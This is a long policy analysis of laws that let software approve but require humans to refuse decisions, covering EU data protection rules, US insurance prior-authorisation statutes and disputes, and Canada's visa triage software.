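When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's page *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, these may include human intervention.

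The guidelines describe the intervention as a thorough reassessment by someone who can change the decision and who considers any new information from the affected person. An organisation normally has a month to respond to the request, and can take two more months if it is complex. The Digital Services Act sets no such deadline for complaints, but its ban on solely automated complaint decisions applies even to the removal of a single trivial post, which Article 22 would not cover.

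Article 22 therefore contains two of the designs from the first section's table. If no exception applies, a person must make the decision from the start. Under the contract and consent exceptions, software decides and a person reviews the decision only if someone asks. Whether an exception applies matters most to people who never ask, because under these two exceptions nobody reviews their decisions.

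### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers argued for years about whether Article 22 restricts automated decisions before anyone objects to them. The text suggests that it does not, because the article is worded as a right and appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, alongside rights that people have to exercise themselves, such as getting a copy of their data. On this reading, a company may automate its decisions and exempt anyone who complains.

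The exceptions are hard to reconcile with reading Article 22 as only a right to object. A company would have no reason to collect explicit consent if it could automate decisions until someone objected. The right to human intervention would also add very little, because people outside the exceptions could already object and have a person decide.

The regulators treated Article 22 as a general prohibition in 2018. The Court of Justice agreed in the SCHUFA case, calling it a prohibition in principle that can be breached even if the individual does not invoke it. German lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* follows the same interpretation.

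Suppose a lender's software refuses 200 people, no exception applies, and ten of them object. Because Article 22 is a prohibition, all 200 refusals are unlawful, including those of people who never learned that software was involved. A regulator can also act against the lender without waiting for a complaint. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the lender would owe a fresh decision only to the ten people who objected.

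### What the organisation has to explain

People can only contest a decision sensibly if they know something of how it was made. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet must tell her more about the assessment, but the authority responsible for enforcing that order declined to do so. She went back to court, and the Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her.

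The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since most people could not use either. The Court suggested that the company might meet this standard by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it might tell her that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

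Dun & Bradstreet also invoked trade secrets. A company that does so must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is a sensible compromise for fraud detection, where full disclosure to every user would help fraudsters.

The same right could help people whom software has banned from a platform. If Hanson's ban was automated, she could have asked Meta which of her data led to it, and a regulator could have examined any claim that the answer would expose Meta's detection methods. But the right gives her information only after the ban and doesn't oblige Meta to restore her account while she waits.

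### Whether approvals count

Article 22 appears to cover favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. It refers to "legal effects" without requiring them to be adverse. The EU's 2016 directive on police data, adopted alongside the GDPR, restricts automated decisions with an "adverse" legal effect, so the lawmakers evidently could have limited Article 22 in the same way. The regulators' guidelines also count both entitlement to a social benefit and denial of one as legal effects.

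The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, let software make decisions about a contract if it granted the person's request or if suitable safeguards were in place. This was asymmetric automation in EU law, because only refusals needed safeguards. The GDPR dropped this distinction.

There is a reasonable case that Article 22 doesn't cover favourable decisions. The preamble's two examples concern credit refusals and recruitment, and being "subject to" a decision sounds like a burden. Forbidding a bank from instantly approving a loan would also be an odd way to protect the borrower. However, the contract and consent exceptions already allow many approvals, so a court can avoid an absurd result without excluding favourable decisions from the article. People who get what they want rarely sue, which may be why courts have paid so little attention to the question.

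An approval can also hurt the person who receives it. Someone automatically approved for a loan far too large for their income may later have good reason to wish that a person had reviewed the application.

### Germany's exception for insurers

When the GDPR removed the general exemption for granted requests, Germany restored part of it. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act allows fully automated decisions on payments and other benefits under an insurance contract if they grant the request of the person concerned. The section relies on the GDPR's permission for national law to authorise such decisions.

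Section 37 puts the "machine grants, human denies" design into statute. The German government had motor insurance in mind. Suppose a driver dents a parked car, and the car's owner claims €900 from the driver's insurer. The owner has no contract with that insurer, so the contract exception in Article 22 does not obviously apply. Section 37 lets the software pay the €900 straight away. If the software would offer only €600, the request has not been granted in full, and the insurer needs another legal basis or a person to decide.

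Under Section 37, software may also refuse all or part of a medical claim if the insurer applies binding fee schedules for treatment. The insurer must then offer human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest the result, and it must tell the claimant about these rights no later than when it announces the refusal. The reasoning seems to be that checking a doctor's bill against a fixed price list takes less judgement than assessing a damaged car. This holds for the arithmetic, but less so for deciding whether the doctor or the insurer chose the right item on the list.

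In the motor example, an approval can also cost someone else money. When the insurer pays the car's owner, the driver may lose a no-claims discount and pay more next year. The only test under Section 37 is whether the claimant got what they asked for. The driver may have a good argument that the dent was already there, but has made no request that the software could refuse. An automatic premium increase would be a separate decision under the driver's own contract, and Article 22 might apply if the increase is large enough.

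### People harmed by a grant to someone else

Article 22 protects the person whom a decision concerns or significantly affects, who may not be the person who made the request. When Instagram's recovery tool let a stranger reset a password, it locked the account's owner out. The owner could argue that Meta had made an automated decision about them, and a serious one if they ran a business through the account. The same argument could apply when a phone company's software moves a customer's number to a thief's SIM card.

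Meta could answer that the tool made a technical error and decided nothing about the owner. It could also rely on the contract exception, since helping owners recover accounts is part of the service. Either answer might succeed, but the Court in SCHUFA read "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and the contract exception would still entitle the owner to human intervention. Nobody appears to have tested the argument in court.

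Even if the owner won, the remedy would come too late to protect their messages. The GDPR's security rules suit this kind of harm better, because they require organisations to prevent unauthorised access and to warn people about serious breaches. Under those rules, the owner also doesn't have to prove that any decision took place.

An automated approval can also affect people who did not apply for it. If a lender's software approves a loan in the name of a victim of identity theft, the victim has a strong claim to be the person concerned, because the software processed their data. The neighbours of a badly chosen tenant do not have a strong claim, because the landlord's software never processed any data about them.

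### Drivers and couriers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Article 22 for people who work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that is equally detrimental. It has no exceptions for contracts or consent, and it protects self-employed workers as well as employees. Software may still open an account or assign a job, subject to the GDPR and the directive's other limits.

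The directive also addresses the problem in the Uber case. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Even a well-trained employee would be a weak safeguard if they could lose a bonus for overriding the software.

A worker can ask for an explanation of a decision that software made or supported, and must receive written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. So a person should be involved before the account closes and again if the worker objects.

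The rule can make it harder to stop an impostor quickly. Suppose a courier's account fails a face check at two in the morning because someone else seems to be using it. Blocking the account for an hour would restrict it, so a person apparently has to decide, and the platform needs staff on duty at that time. Passengers are safer if the platform can block an impostor immediately. A short block that ends automatically unless a person confirms it would harm an innocent courier much less than a permanent ban, but the directive's wording does not clearly allow one.

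EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Until a country does so, workers there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although national courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The European Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, but that does little to help a courier whose account has just been closed. In the meantime, workers can fall back on Article 22, which applies directly in every member state.

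### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. In the Council, the governments of the member states preferred to stay closer to the existing text. Their version below comes from the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May.

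| Version | General rule | Contract exception |
|---|---|---|
| In force | People have "the right not to be subject to" such a decision | The decision must be "necessary" for the contract |
| Commission proposal | Such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" an exception applies | Necessary, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means" |
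| Council draft, May 2026 | People "shall have the right not to be subject to" such a decision, "unless" an exception applies | Necessary; the preamble adds that automation is possible even if a human could decide |

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new opening sounds more permissive, but it lets software decide "only where" an exception applies, so it still forbids automated decisions in all other cases. It is arguably clearer than the present text, which needed a court judgment to establish that it was a prohibition.

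The change to the contract exception matters more. At present, a small lender that receives 50 applications a day would have trouble showing that it needs software to refuse them, because its staff could read that many. Under the Commission's wording, its staff's ability to do so would no longer count against it. The lender would still have to connect the decision to the contract and offer human intervention on request afterwards, but a person would no longer make the first decision.

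The Council has partly resisted the changes to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. However, the preamble to the May draft still states that an organisation is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could make it. It adds that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. This comparison covers only automated methods, so it would not require the small lender to consider using its staff. Judges could still use the preamble to interpret the word "necessary".

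In June the Council's presidency left both the article and this part of the preamble unchanged, according to its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the European Union, 2026). In the note, the presidency argues that simplification should not substantively revise the GDPR's core principles. It also reports many governments' concern that the Commission had provided no impact assessment.

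The Council still took months to agree. Ambassadors were due to approve a negotiating position, but the item came off their agenda and passed to the incoming Irish presidency, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's summary of the main changes, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22. The May wording is therefore a good indication of what the governments want, but not proof of the final text.

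The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 10 February 2026. White reports that they opposed a narrower definition of personal data, which the Council also rejected. The definition affects whom Article 22 protects, because the article covers only people whose personal data an organisation processes.

According to Rudl, the European Parliament has not yet adopted a position but should do so in February 2027. Its lead members presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reports that the draft would strengthen privacy protections and drop some of the relief for businesses.

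Parliament may not adopt that draft, as members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, sorts them by their effect on privacy. It rates 248 of the 372 from the European People's Party, the largest group, as harmful and 24 as beneficial. The ratings are a campaign's judgement and cover the whole GDPR, but they suggest that Parliament is far from united. Once Parliament agrees on a position, it must negotiate a common text with the Council. The present Article 22 applies until that text becomes law.

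### Access requests from dismissed workers

Another part of the Omnibus could affect people who want to contest a decision. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes "other than the protection of their data". *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights at work. A company could argue that a driver who wants evidence for a dismissal case is not really interested in data protection. The article covers a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal weakens the rights of all workers in the EU.

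The Council's May draft is narrower because an organisation would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. The preamble's examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, but also making a request to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company might try to use the second example against a driver who is suing it, although seeking evidence for a genuine claim is hardly an abuse. The drivers in Amsterdam had to force Uber to explain itself before they could show how little its reviewers contributed.

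### Britain's replacement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. For most personal data, British organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to let software make a significant decision alone, but they must inform the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

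A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging this must consider "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. This raises a question much like the one in the SCHUFA case, since a clerk who always follows a credit score may not be meaningfully involved. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could tighten or relax the test without a new Act of Parliament.

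The British approach is easier to apply, because a lender doesn't have to prove that automation is necessary before using it. It also gives applicants a faster answer, which many will prefer. But it relies more on applicants to request human intervention. If a British lender's software wrongly refuses 60 people and only six of them ask for a person to review the decision, the other 54 refusals stand, and the lender hasn't broken any rule by leaving those decisions to software.

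## Health insurance rules that let software approve but not refuse care

Germany's insurance exception lets software refuse some medical claims, provided the claimant can turn to a person afterwards. Several US states are stricter. They let an insurer's software approve treatment, but require a licensed clinician to make any refusal on medical grounds.

### From request to outside review

*Prior authorisation* is an insurer's approval before treatment. Suppose an 80-year-old woman has had hip surgery, and her hospital doctor wants her to spend three weeks in a nursing facility learning to walk again. The hospital sends the insurer a request with her records. The insurer checks whether her policy covers such stays and whether she needs one (*medical necessity*). It can then approve the full stay, approve only ten days or refuse.

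If the insurer refuses, the woman or her doctor can appeal to the insurer, and if it refuses again, an outside reviewer can decide. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, pays doctors and hospitals directly in its traditional form, while in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to provide the cover. According to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, a Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own refusal must automatically send the case to the outside reviewer. In many other plans, the patient has to request the outside review.

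Software is better suited to approving care than refusing it. If the records meet every written criterion, there is usually little left to decide. If they don't, the patient may not need the treatment, but the hospital may also have left out a page, or the criteria may not account for her case.

### Cigna's PxDx and UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Two disputes made automated refusals a political issue. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. It compared each treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and passed mismatches to company doctors to refuse. According to internal records the journalists saw, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

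Cigna replied that PxDx was simple matching software for mostly inexpensive procedures, and that nobody went without care because of it, since it ran after treatment. This timing does distinguish it from prior authorisation, which is decided before treatment. An insurer that wrongly refuses a bill can pay it later, though debt collectors may have been calling the patient in the meantime.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They allege that their plans promised a decision by a medical director and that the doctors merely signed what the software produced. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed.

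The second dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with earlier ones. In November 2023 the families of two Medicare Advantage members who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the estimates to stop paying for nursing care too early, against the advice of the patients' doctors. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, but they base that figure on successful appeals, which can't establish how often the tool was wrong. UnitedHealth says that its medical directors, not nH Predict, make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith.

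Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true. Both cases depend largely on whether a human really made the decision, as the insurer had promised. A law that required only a doctor's signature would not have stopped PxDx, because doctors signed the refusals.

### California's SB 1120 and later state laws

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional "may deny or modify requests for authorization" for reasons of medical necessity. Clinicians already had this role under earlier law, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The bill added a clause, quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2024), that forbids AI tools to "deny, delay or modify health care services" for reasons of medical necessity.

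The next sentence of the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. Software may probably still approve care, because the prohibition lists only unfavourable outcomes and the bill's author described its purpose the same way in a statement on the California Senate website. Read alone, though, the sentence about clinicians could prohibit automatic approvals too, since an approval also determines that the treatment is necessary.

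The word "delay" is harder to apply, because software that approves the clear cases at once and sends the rest to a clinician makes the second group wait. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant to prohibit that wait, since the design requires it. The word makes more sense as a ban on software that leaves a request undecided or keeps asking for more documents.

The California Medical Association sponsored the bill. Its members see the harm when insurers refuse necessary care, but they also earn money from the treatments that insurers approve.

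Other states have written the rule differently:

- In Texas, SB 815 has since 1 September 2025 forbidden the companies that review requests to let an automated system make a refusal "wholly or partly".
- In Maryland, HB 820 came into force on 1 October 2025. Like California's law, it forbids AI tools to deny, delay or modify care.
- In Arizona, HB 2175 has since 1 July 2026 required a medical director to review each refusal on medical grounds individually. The director must use independent judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

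The Texas law could be the strictest of the three because of the word "partly". If software recommends a refusal and a doctor agrees, the software has arguably made part of the decision. Arizona's law comes closest to addressing the problem in the Cigna case because it regulates what the doctor has to do. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a file would have trouble showing independent judgement.

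All these laws leave large gaps. Federal law generally exempts health plans from state insurance rules when the employer pays workers' medical claims itself, and these plans cover most Americans who have insurance through a job. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. The state laws concern medical necessity, so an insurer's software may still be able to reject a request because a form is incomplete or the policy excludes the treatment.

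Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and requesting a proposal for a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so insurers must still follow the state insurance rules unless Congress or a court removes them.

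### How many refusals nobody tests

The best data on refusals and appeals come from Medicare Advantage. In 2024 its insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

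That means about 470,000 refusals were appealed, and some 380,000 of those appeals succeeded. The other 3.6 million refusals were never appealed. Even if only one in ten of those was wrong, that would be about 360,000 more mistakes, almost as many as the successful appeals corrected.

Insurers have since published percentages for 2025. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of appealed refusals. They did not have to publish the number of requests or appeals, so nobody can repeat the calculation for 2025.

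The apparent rise in the refusal rate, from 7.7% to 12%, may be partly due to how the rates were averaged. For 2025, KFF weighted each insurer's rate by its membership because it lacked the number of requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth received about one request per member and refused 12.8%, while Elevance received three and refused 4.2%. If each had 100 members, they would together refuse about 25 of 400 requests, or 6.3%, but averaging their rates by membership gives 8.5%.

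Refusals are far more common for care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises the figures in the table, which come from the inspector general of the federal health department. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Care requested | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals never appealed, per 1,000 requests |
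|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 68 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 98 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 373 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 416 |

The nursing facility figures come from 19 insurers in June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of those requests and refused 14%, compared with 11% for requests that insurers handled themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). These figures do not confirm the allegations about nH Predict, because the lawsuit is about ending stays that had already begun, while the inspector general counted refusals to admit patients. The summary of the findings also does not attribute those refusals to software.

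A reversal rate of 95% is hard to explain if the first reviews were careful, although some hospitals may have sent the missing records only on appeal. An insurer may also reverse a refusal for tactical reasons, because any refusal it upholds goes to the outside reviewer, and losing there lowers its public quality rating. Because fewer than one in five patients appeal, an insurer could refuse freely, reverse every refusal that a patient appeals and still save money.

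Federal rules already require a physician or another suitable professional to review any Medicare Advantage refusal on medical grounds, so these figures come from insurers working under a rule much like California's. The required review evidently did not prevent them from issuing many refusals that they later reversed.

### WISeR, Medicare's own experiment

Doctors have seldom needed advance approval for treatments under traditional Medicare. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, began requiring it for selected treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These states have 6.4 million Medicare beneficiaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. The WISeR pilot should run until the end of 2031 and covers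 treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds.

A technology company handles the requests in each state. A doctor's office uploads the patient's records, and the company's software compares them with Medicare's existing criteria. CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The head of Humata, one of the companies, described an "immediate yes" in KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. But the software may not refuse a request, and a clinician with relevant expertise must review it before the company turns it down.

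That clinician works for the company. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company receives a share of what Medicare would typically have spent on a treatment it refuses, and nothing for an approval. The share can be as high as 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

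CMS has tried to counteract this incentive. A company gets one payment per patient for each treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it has to process resubmissions at its own expense. It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and pays less to companies with low scores for accuracy and speed. But records EFF obtained show that a low score reduces payments by only 5–10%. If a refused procedure would have cost Medicare $5,000 and the company's share is 20%, with no other deductions, a company with good scores earns $1,000 and one with the worst scores earns $900.

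The threat of losing the payment on appeal may also be weak. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. But a formal appeal is possible only after Medicare has rejected a claim for payment, so the patient must first have the treatment and risk having to pay for it. Patients who can't take that risk can't appeal. In traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation programmes, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals, overturning fewer than 2% of all refusals.

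#### Early results

The companies struggled from the start. EFF sued CMS for its records. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), a Newsweek article, describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company there had promised initial decisions within three days. In Arizona, the company had sent no decision letters by late February. The companies that replied blamed a rushed launch and said they had fixed most of the problems.

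The rule about clinicians does not help patients in such a backlog. Nobody has refused them care, so no clinician has to look at their case, but they still go without treatment. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. A Democratic senator who opposes the pilot published the survey, and hospitals lose income when procedures are late, but CMS's own letters make the delays credible.

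Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in WISeR's first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. In the older programmes, CMS refused 22.9% of requests in 2024. WISeR covers treatments chosen because doctors overuse them, and doctors' offices were still learning which documents to send, so a higher refusal rate was to be expected. Even so, CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions.

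*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the first independent estimate of the pilot's effect, published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and other targeted treatments by about 20%, while treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data included patients without Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

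These effects are large for such a short period, and they suggest that the pilot can reduce treatments that often do little good. They don't show which patients went without. Some of the missing injections would probably have been useless, some might have helped, and others may only have been delayed by the backlog.

Congress has not agreed on whether to end the WISeR pilot. In June, a Republican-led House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The temporary law that now funds the government, including WISeR, expires on 11 December 2026.

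### Delay, cost and unnecessary treatment

Supporters of approve-only rules point mainly to the harm a wrong refusal can do. When Medicare Advantage insurers initially refused care after a hospital stay, patients waited five to six days longer for it on average. In that time, the woman with the new hip may lose strength that she never fully regains, even if she wins her appeal and gets into the nursing facility. If the insurer wrongly approves her stay, it loses some money. Her doctor has also examined her and recommended the stay, so an automatic approval would follow that recommendation, while an automatic refusal would overrule it without another clinician looking at the case.

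*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that, however accurate the software is, people facing a serious decision by the state are owed a judgement by another human being, who could one day be in their position and can understand what the loss means. This applies fairly naturally to Medicare, and many people would expect the same of a private insurer. Requiring a human decision doesn't help patients, though, if the reviewer never reads the file.

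Requiring clinicians to review refusals would cost less than it might seem. If a clinician had spent ten minutes on each of the 4.1 million refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2024, that would have taken about 680,000 hours. At $150 an hour, the total is roughly $100 million, or $3 a year for each of the 33 million members. The actual cost would be higher, because clinicians also have to read the requests that software could not approve but that turn out to be justified. Even three times that amount would add less than a dollar a month per member.

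A more serious problem is that clinicians may sign denials without reading the files, as they allegedly did at Cigna. An approve-only rule can make this worse by putting a doctor's name on a decision that software has in effect made. Supporters can reply that the rule should therefore be strengthened. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is a start, and a regulator could also ask insurers for the time spent on each file and the share of the software's suggestions that each clinician rejects. Those records would reveal 1.2-second reviews, but they would not show whether a longer review was done well.

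Paying the reviewer's employer for each refusal also undermines the rule. WISeR's clinicians may be conscientious, but the company that hires them, sets their workload and can dismiss them earns nothing when they approve care. CMS could keep the human check and remove this pressure by paying the company a fixed fee per decision. It already pays the regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims by covering their costs.

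Approve-only rules also don't stop software from approving care that it shouldn't. If it approves too much, members pay through higher premiums, and taxpayers pay in Medicare. Unnecessary procedures can also harm patients. CMS justifies WISeR partly by the pain, bleeding and infections they cause, and a surgeon can't fully undo an operation to implant an unneeded nerve stimulator.

Even if few doctors cheat, those few can exploit automatic approval by submitting many requests and learning which words in a patient's record get an immediate yes. The usual reply to this concern is that the doctor and patient have already agreed on the treatment and that cheating is rare. An official responsible for WISeR conceded to KFF Health News that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. An insurer that wants fast approvals could have clinicians check a random sample of them afterwards,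 which would catch this kind of abuse without making honest patients wait. For an implant, that check would come too late for the first patients, so there is a good case for also having a clinician review those requests before approval.

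## Visas, travel permits and public benefits

Canada's immigration department lets software approve part of a visitor visa application, but only an officer can refuse the application. The US insurance laws require insurers to handle treatment requests in much the same way.

### How Canada sorts visitor visa applications

Suppose a woman in Lagos wants to spend a month with her daughter in Toronto. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has to decide whether she is *eligible* for a visa, which depends partly on her finances and whether she is likely to leave on time. It also has to decide whether she is *admissible*, which involves security and criminal record checks.

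Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes how the department uses software to process applications. If the software classifies an application as routine, it approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer then checks the applicant's admissibility and makes the final decision, which can overturn the software's approval. If the software classifies the application as complex, an officer assesses everything. The software never refuses an application or recommends refusing one.

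Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps the sorting rules secret to prevent fraud. One example of a simple case is an applicant whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. Officers wrote some of the rules, and machine learning produced others from past applications by estimating how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one.

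The software therefore learns from what officers decided, not from whether visitors went home on time. If officers have been too harsh on people from one country, the software will probably classify fewer of them as routine. This is a concern because in 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was a factor in the low approval rate for study permits among French-speaking African applicants, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Those were study permits rather than visitor visas, but the same department decides both.

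*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines IRCC's impact assessment and a peer review of the software by Canada's National Research Council. The model is a decision tree, which sorts applications using a series of if-then questions. The reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

IRCC began using the software in 2018 for applications from China and India, and extended it in January 2022 to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). The department says that simple files get through the eligibility assessment 87% faster, but must then wait for an officer. It also sends a share of the software's approvals to officers for a full review, which can reveal false grants.

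No general rule seems to require IRCC to leave refusals to officers. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) puts the visa software at impact level 2, a level at which the Treasury Board's directive lets software decide without direct human involvement. Canada's immigration law also permits automated systems to make decisions, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. The approve-only design therefore looks like departmental policy, which a future minister could change without Parliament's approval.

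Software can handle the whole approval for some travellers to Canada. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the electronic travel authorisation, which many visa-exempt visitors need, and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians. In both, software can approve eligibility, clear admissibility and make the final decision, using only rules that officers wrote.

### Longer waits for everyone else

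Approve-only software appears to harm nobody, because if it doesn't approve a woman applying from Lagos, an officer still decides her application, as would have happened without it. She might even get a faster decision if officers spend the time they save on applications like hers.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) examined a tool used for people in Canada whose spouse or partner was sponsoring them for permanent residence. The tool automatically approved some applicants' eligibility and sent the rest to officers. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) had intended to move staff so that both groups would wait about equally long, but applications with an automatic eligibility approval took an average of 7.7 months and the others 9.5 months. IRCC had finalised 67% of the first group and 51% of the second. The tool sent almost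 all Haitian applicants to officers, and they waited twice as long for a final decision.

These figures do not prove that the tool lengthened anyone's wait. Complex applications take longer anyway, and IRCC argued in its *Responses to the OAG’s Report on Permanent Residents* (2024) that equal processing times were "not expected nor possible". The Auditor General accepted that complexity might explain part of the gap, but found that IRCC had never measured how much. A comparison with equally complex applications from before the tool existed would be more informative.

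The tool could also make some people wait longer, because Canada sets annual targets for new permanent residents and officers finalise a fixed number of applications each year. Suppose there are 1,000 places and 1,500 qualified applicants, 900 with simple applications and 600 with complex ones. If officers take applications in order of arrival, and both kinds arrive evenly, about 200 people with complex applications will wait until next year. If officers finalise the simple ones first, all 900 get a place, and 500 people with complex applications wait. According to the Auditor General, IRCC knew that it was leaving the manual applications behind to meet its higher targets.

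Visitor visas are not part of those targets, so faster approvals for some applicants need not take places from others. The woman in Lagos then benefits if IRCC uses the officer time it saves on complex visitor applications, but not if it uses that time on another programme.

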